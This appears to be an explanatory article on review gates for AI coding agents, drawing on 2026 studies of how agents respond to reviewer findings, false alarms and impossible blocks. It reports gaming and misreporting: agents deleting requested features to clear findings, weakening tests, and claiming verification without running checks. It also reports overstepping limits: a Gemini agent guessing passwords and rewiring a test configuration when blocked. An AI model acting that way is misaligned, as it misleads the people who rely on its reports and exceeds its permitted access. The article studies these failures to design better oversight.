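*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested what agents do with correct findings. The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in service code. Claude Code worked on each pull request with three models, five times alone and five times with findings from a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The agent could make one more pass if problems remained. A run counted as repaired only if every defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

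| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed, with deletion check | Feature removed, without deletion check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 7 of 125 runs | 19 of 125 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 2 of 125 runs | 29 of 125 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 0 of 125 runs | 17 of 125 runs |

The last two columns concern a shortcut in which the agent clears a finding by deleting the file that contains it, along with the feature the user asked for. The checker normally warns the agent when a newly added file disappears, and deletions became much more common without that warning. A gate that checks only whether the reported fault is gone would accept these deletions, so the second review needs the user's request as well as the earlier findings.

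Part of the gain comes from finding the defects, which the agents working alone had to do for themselves. Wynter's company also sells the checker. Still, Haiku failed in 31% of runs even with located findings. In 21 of those runs its work looked repaired, but the code didn't compile or the feature was lost. (The agents had no build tools, so a worker in a normal project could catch some of this.)

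Fixing the reported fault may also leave the task unfinished. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced defects to false claims in agents' reasoning and corrected those claims. In runs with several important false claims, 91 of 102 single corrections fixed the linked defect, but only 9 resolved the task. In runs with only one such claim, correcting it resolved the task in 12 of 80 cases. The agents changed a median of 13 lines after a correction, compared with 101 in their original patches, so they did little beyond what the correction required. A reviewer that reports one fault per block may therefore need many rounds. It should list everything it finds the first time, then check the whole task again after the repair.

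The worker's account of a repair is weak evidence that the repair works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran the measurements attached to 23 performance fixes by coding agents. The claimed improvement appeared in full in 6 cases, in part in 4 and not at all in 13. Projects had rejected all 23 fixes, so the failure rate is probably higher than for agents' fixes in general. One fix made a browser tool 1.19 times faster, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page, a fault that repeating the speed test alone would have missed.

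### When the finding is wrong

An agent that gives in to mistaken criticism can spoil good work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls this a false reversal. In one example, an agent's code passed all 153 tests. After a complaint that named no failing case, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version failed three of the tests.

Among the five Gemini models Bui tested, the rate of false reversals on one set of patch reviews ranged from 8.9% for Gemini 4.0 Argon to 28.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Telling an agent to stand firm reduced false reversals only by making it reject valid criticism too.

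A private record worked better, provided the agent wrote it before reading the complaint. The record listed the agent's main claims about its work, the evidence for each and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the agent's confidence was at least 0.5 and the complaint was vague, the agent kept the work and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, the agent tested that case and changed the code only if the test revealed an error. With this record, false reversals in the patch reviews fell to 0.23% or less for every model. Writing the same record after reading the complaint produced very little of this improvement.

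The criticism Bui studied came from real or simulated users, but Codex also presents a hook's reason as if the user had sent it. A gate can easily get a similar record, because the worker writes its final message before the hook runs, and its standing instructions can require that message to list what it did and didn't test. If the gate then blocks, its reason should name a failing case and ask the worker to reproduce it before editing anything.

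### How many blocks are right

Even a fairly good reviewer can produce more false alarms than correct blocks if most of the work is sound. In the earlier example, a worker left faults in 30 of 100 tasks and the reviewer missed 57.5% of them, so it caught about 13. If it also flagged 20% of the 70 sound tasks, it would produce 14 false alarms.

- Correct blocks: 30 × 0.425 = 12.75
- False alarms: 70 × 0.20 = 14
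- All blocks: 26.75, of which 12.75 (48%) are right

In general, if p is the share of tasks with a fault, c the share of faulty tasks the reviewer catches and f the share of sound tasks it flags, then

share of blocks that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

As the share of tasks containing a fault (p) falls, correct blocks become rarer and false alarms more common. With these rates, most blocks are wrong once p is below 32%.

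Whether the gate still helps depends on how the worker responds to each kind of block. Suppose the worker repairs 70% of the faulty tasks that the reviewer catches and breaks 10% of the sound tasks that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Both figures are invented. The last column of the table shows the resulting change in the number of sound tasks.

| Faulty tasks per 100 | Correct blocks | False alarms | Blocks that are right | Net gain in sound tasks |
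| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 21.25 | 10 | 68% | +13.9 |
| 30 | 12.75 | 14 | 48% | +7.5 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 16 | 35% | +4.4 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 18 | 19% | +1.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 19 | 10% | −0.4 |

A gate can be worthwhile even when most of its blocks are wrong, because a careful worker often responds to a false alarm without damaging its work. But if a worker leaves faults in fewer than about 6% of tasks, this gate would break more than it repairs. In one real case, 91% of Claude's contest programs passed before GPT-5.5 reviewed them, and fewer passed afterward.

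Reviews of real projects also contain many false alarms. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. False positives were the most common cause, at 43.3% of rejections, and intentional design trade-offs accounted for another 23.7%. In the discussions counted by *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers accepted an AI reviewer's comment 114 times and called one factually wrong or a false positive 63 times. One AI reviewer warned that a change would break the build by removing Java setup steps, which had never existed. These are counts of comments rather than changes, so they don't give the share of sound changes that a gate would block.

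### Blocks that the worker can't satisfy

A reviewer may demand something impossible, such as a passing test run when the worker has no permission to read the test files. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behave when stuck. It changed the environment of 102 repair tasks in up to twelve ways, for example by making the source files read-only. Some obstacles cleared after a retry, some still allowed a useful but untested repair, and six kinds required outside help. Eight models attempted the tasks, with up to 80 steps per run. For each lasting obstacle, the study used fixed rules to mark the step at which the agent's tool results had shown what was wrong.

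When the agents could complete a task only with outside help, they saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash couldn't edit the source files it needed to repair. It tried guessing passwords, altered a test configuration file so that the tests would run substitute code, and ran out of steps. A gate that repeatedly blocks on an impossible condition may lead a worker to behave similarly.

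A tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that reached a limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The drawback was small. Ten runs asked for help with a fault that cleared after two failed calls, and all ten submitted empty patches.

Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used this tool. Chen and colleagues therefore gave it a reminder in a separate experiment on 102 other tasks, each with five kinds of obstacle. When the recorded errors matched a known pattern, the harness listed them and prompted the agent to consider what work was still possible. The reminder followed fixed rules, and no second model reviewed the work. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle once and the agent continued. With the reminder, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%, and solved 21.8% of tasks, up from 7.6%.

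The reminder did not clearly make the agent's claims about its own checks more reliable. Chen and colleagues counted runs in which the agent declared its work verified without having run a relevant check since its last edit. Before any help arrived, the reminder lowered the count from 13 to 5 of 510 runs. But over whole trajectories, the count was 22 without the reminder and 32 with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.156).

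The total is higher with the reminder most likely because 217 runs continued after receiving help, compared with 83 without it, and each continued run gave the agent another chance to make an unsupported claim. If the early cases also count towards the totals, the continued runs added 27 cases with the reminder (about 12% of those runs) and 9 without it (about 11%). A reminder about an obstacle may therefore do little to make the final report more honest. The counts are rough, because one AI assistant judged the claims and could see the overall results. Still, they are a good reason for a gate to look for the test output itself when a worker returns from a block and says it has verified the repair.

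### When the work was already correct

False alarms make agents rework correct code, but agents also do this without being blocked. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Yang, Xue and colleagues at Huawei replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models. They scored the patch at intermediate points with hidden tests to see whether the agent could have stopped earlier.

The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one of the two harnesses, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had. When asked at that first pass whether to submit, the agent said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests.

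They then compared two ways of deciding for the agent when to stop. One was a rule that stopped the run once the agent's tests had passed twice on the same patch. The other was a fresh session of the same model, which saw the issue, the patch and the passing test's output and judged whether to submit. On the same 386 runs, the rule saved 20.8% of the cost and the judge saved 14.0% after counting its own calls. Each lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points.

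The judge decided that the agent should continue on 160 (59%) of the 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. That false-alarm rate is almost three times the one in the example above. A reviewer that can run code might be less cautious, but this one did worse than a script that counted passing tests.

The comparison measures savings and doesn't show that counting tests is a good way to find faults. In the second harness, where the agent kept improving its patches for longer, the rule saved 54.2% and lost 2.8 points, while the judge saved 32.5% and lost 2.3. In a replication in the first harness, the rule saved 22.8% and lost 1.0 point, but a loss of more than 2 points couldn't be ruled out.

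Yang and colleagues break down the effect of stopping early into three factors:

change in solved tasks = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those whose patch would have changed afterwards, and δ is the share of those changes that would have fixed the patch minus the share that would have broken it. In the second harness, the rule stopped 88% of runs, 40% of those would have changed, and δ was 0.08, which gives the loss of 2.8 points. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, so stopping early helped because later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Changes made after a block with no specific finding may also do more harm than good, since such a block gives the worker more time but no new information. Before using these blocks, a team should check whether its worker's late edits tend to help.

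### What passing tests can miss

In about 30% of the runs that the researchers' detector marked as passing, the patch failed the hidden tests. The researchers examined what the agent had tested in 893 runs. In 52% of them, it had run the file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, yet 28% of those patches were wrong. When it had run other tests from the repository, 40% were wrong.

Tests can miss behaviour that nobody thought to check, a requirement the worker left out, or an assumption that the code and the test share. The worker may also have weakened the tests, as in the auth.ts example. In the first harness, 25–34% of the runs with a passing test had a faulty patch at that point, but only 2–6% went on to fix it. A reviewer is most useful for catching these faults, because the worker has stopped looking for them.

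A script that checks finished work can have similar gaps. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a set of such checks on deliberately damaged work. The checks accepted none of the damaged items in the original set, but they accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%) when the damage was of a new kind. For three releases, one check had approved data processing agreements that had all the right headings but no text beneath them. A perfect score on known faults may only mean that the test set no longer includes any faults the check would miss.

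### Delay and usage

Every block requires at least one more worker reply and, if the gate checks the repair, another review. In the example with 30 faulty tasks, 100 turns would need about 127 reviews if each block led to one more. Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.8 minutes and $2.97 per review in CRBugBench, so these reviews would take about 21 hours and cost about $376, excluding repairs. A cheap reviewer greatly reduces this, as the increases of 25% or less in the Cornell and Alibaba experiment show.

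OpenAI's README for its Codex plugin, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms (2026), warns that the gate can trap the two agents in a long exchange that quickly uses up the user's allowance. The reviews count towards the user's Codex limits, while the repairs use Claude, so one long disagreement can use up both allowances. A smaller reviewing model lowers the cost, but the README's sample settings are inconsistent. The text describes GPT-5.4 mini at "high" reasoning effort, while the code sets "xhigh".

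Running the review in the background avoids the wait but still adds to usage. OpenRouter limits its quick check to 10 seconds and estimates that a full review inside the hook would need 300 seconds.

Cost per run can also mislead because it ignores the success rate. In Wynter's experiment, findings raised the average cost of a Sonnet run from $0.06 to $0.17 but nearly doubled its success rate, so the cost per repaired pull request rose only from about $0.13 to $0.19. Fable working alone cost about $2.03 per repair. These figures leave out the checker's licence, but they suggest that a mid-sized worker with good findings can be better value than a larger worker with none.

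### When to stop blocking

The simplest protection is a limit on rounds. The gate's own script should enforce it, because Claude Code's cap resets whenever the worker uses a tool. A limit of two or three blocks is a reasonable start, since later rounds added little in the experiment that tested up to four. A round can still be long, so an unattended gate also needs a limit on total time or spending.

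Blocking only on severe findings reduces interruptions but makes the remaining blocks only slightly more likely to be correct. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, such a filter kept 70.0% of the outside reviewers' correct findings and 54.7% of their false ones. As a rough estimate, applying those rates to the example would leave 8.9 correct blocks and 7.7 false alarms. The share of correct blocks would rise from 48% to 54%, but the number of faulty tasks that pass the gate would rise from 17.25 to about 21. The gate can still show the user the less severe findings as a warning.

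A gate can also skip turns that changed no files, as OpenRouter's redline does. This makes sense for code review but not for checking the worker's claims, because a turn with no edits can still include a false claim that the tests ran.

Some disagreements between the worker and the reviewer should go to a person. A design trade-off may look like a fault to the reviewer, and both models may be unaware of what the user intended. If the worker answers a finding with evidence and the reviewer repeats it without a new failing case, another round is unlikely to settle it. The gate can then let the turn end and show the user both positions.

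That message should include the worker's progress. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 requests for help from their stuck agents. Nearly all fully described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had verified. A gate that hands a dispute to the user can prompt the worker for those three things and attach the diff and the latest test output, so that the user doesn't have to read the whole session to decide whether the worker or the reviewer is right.
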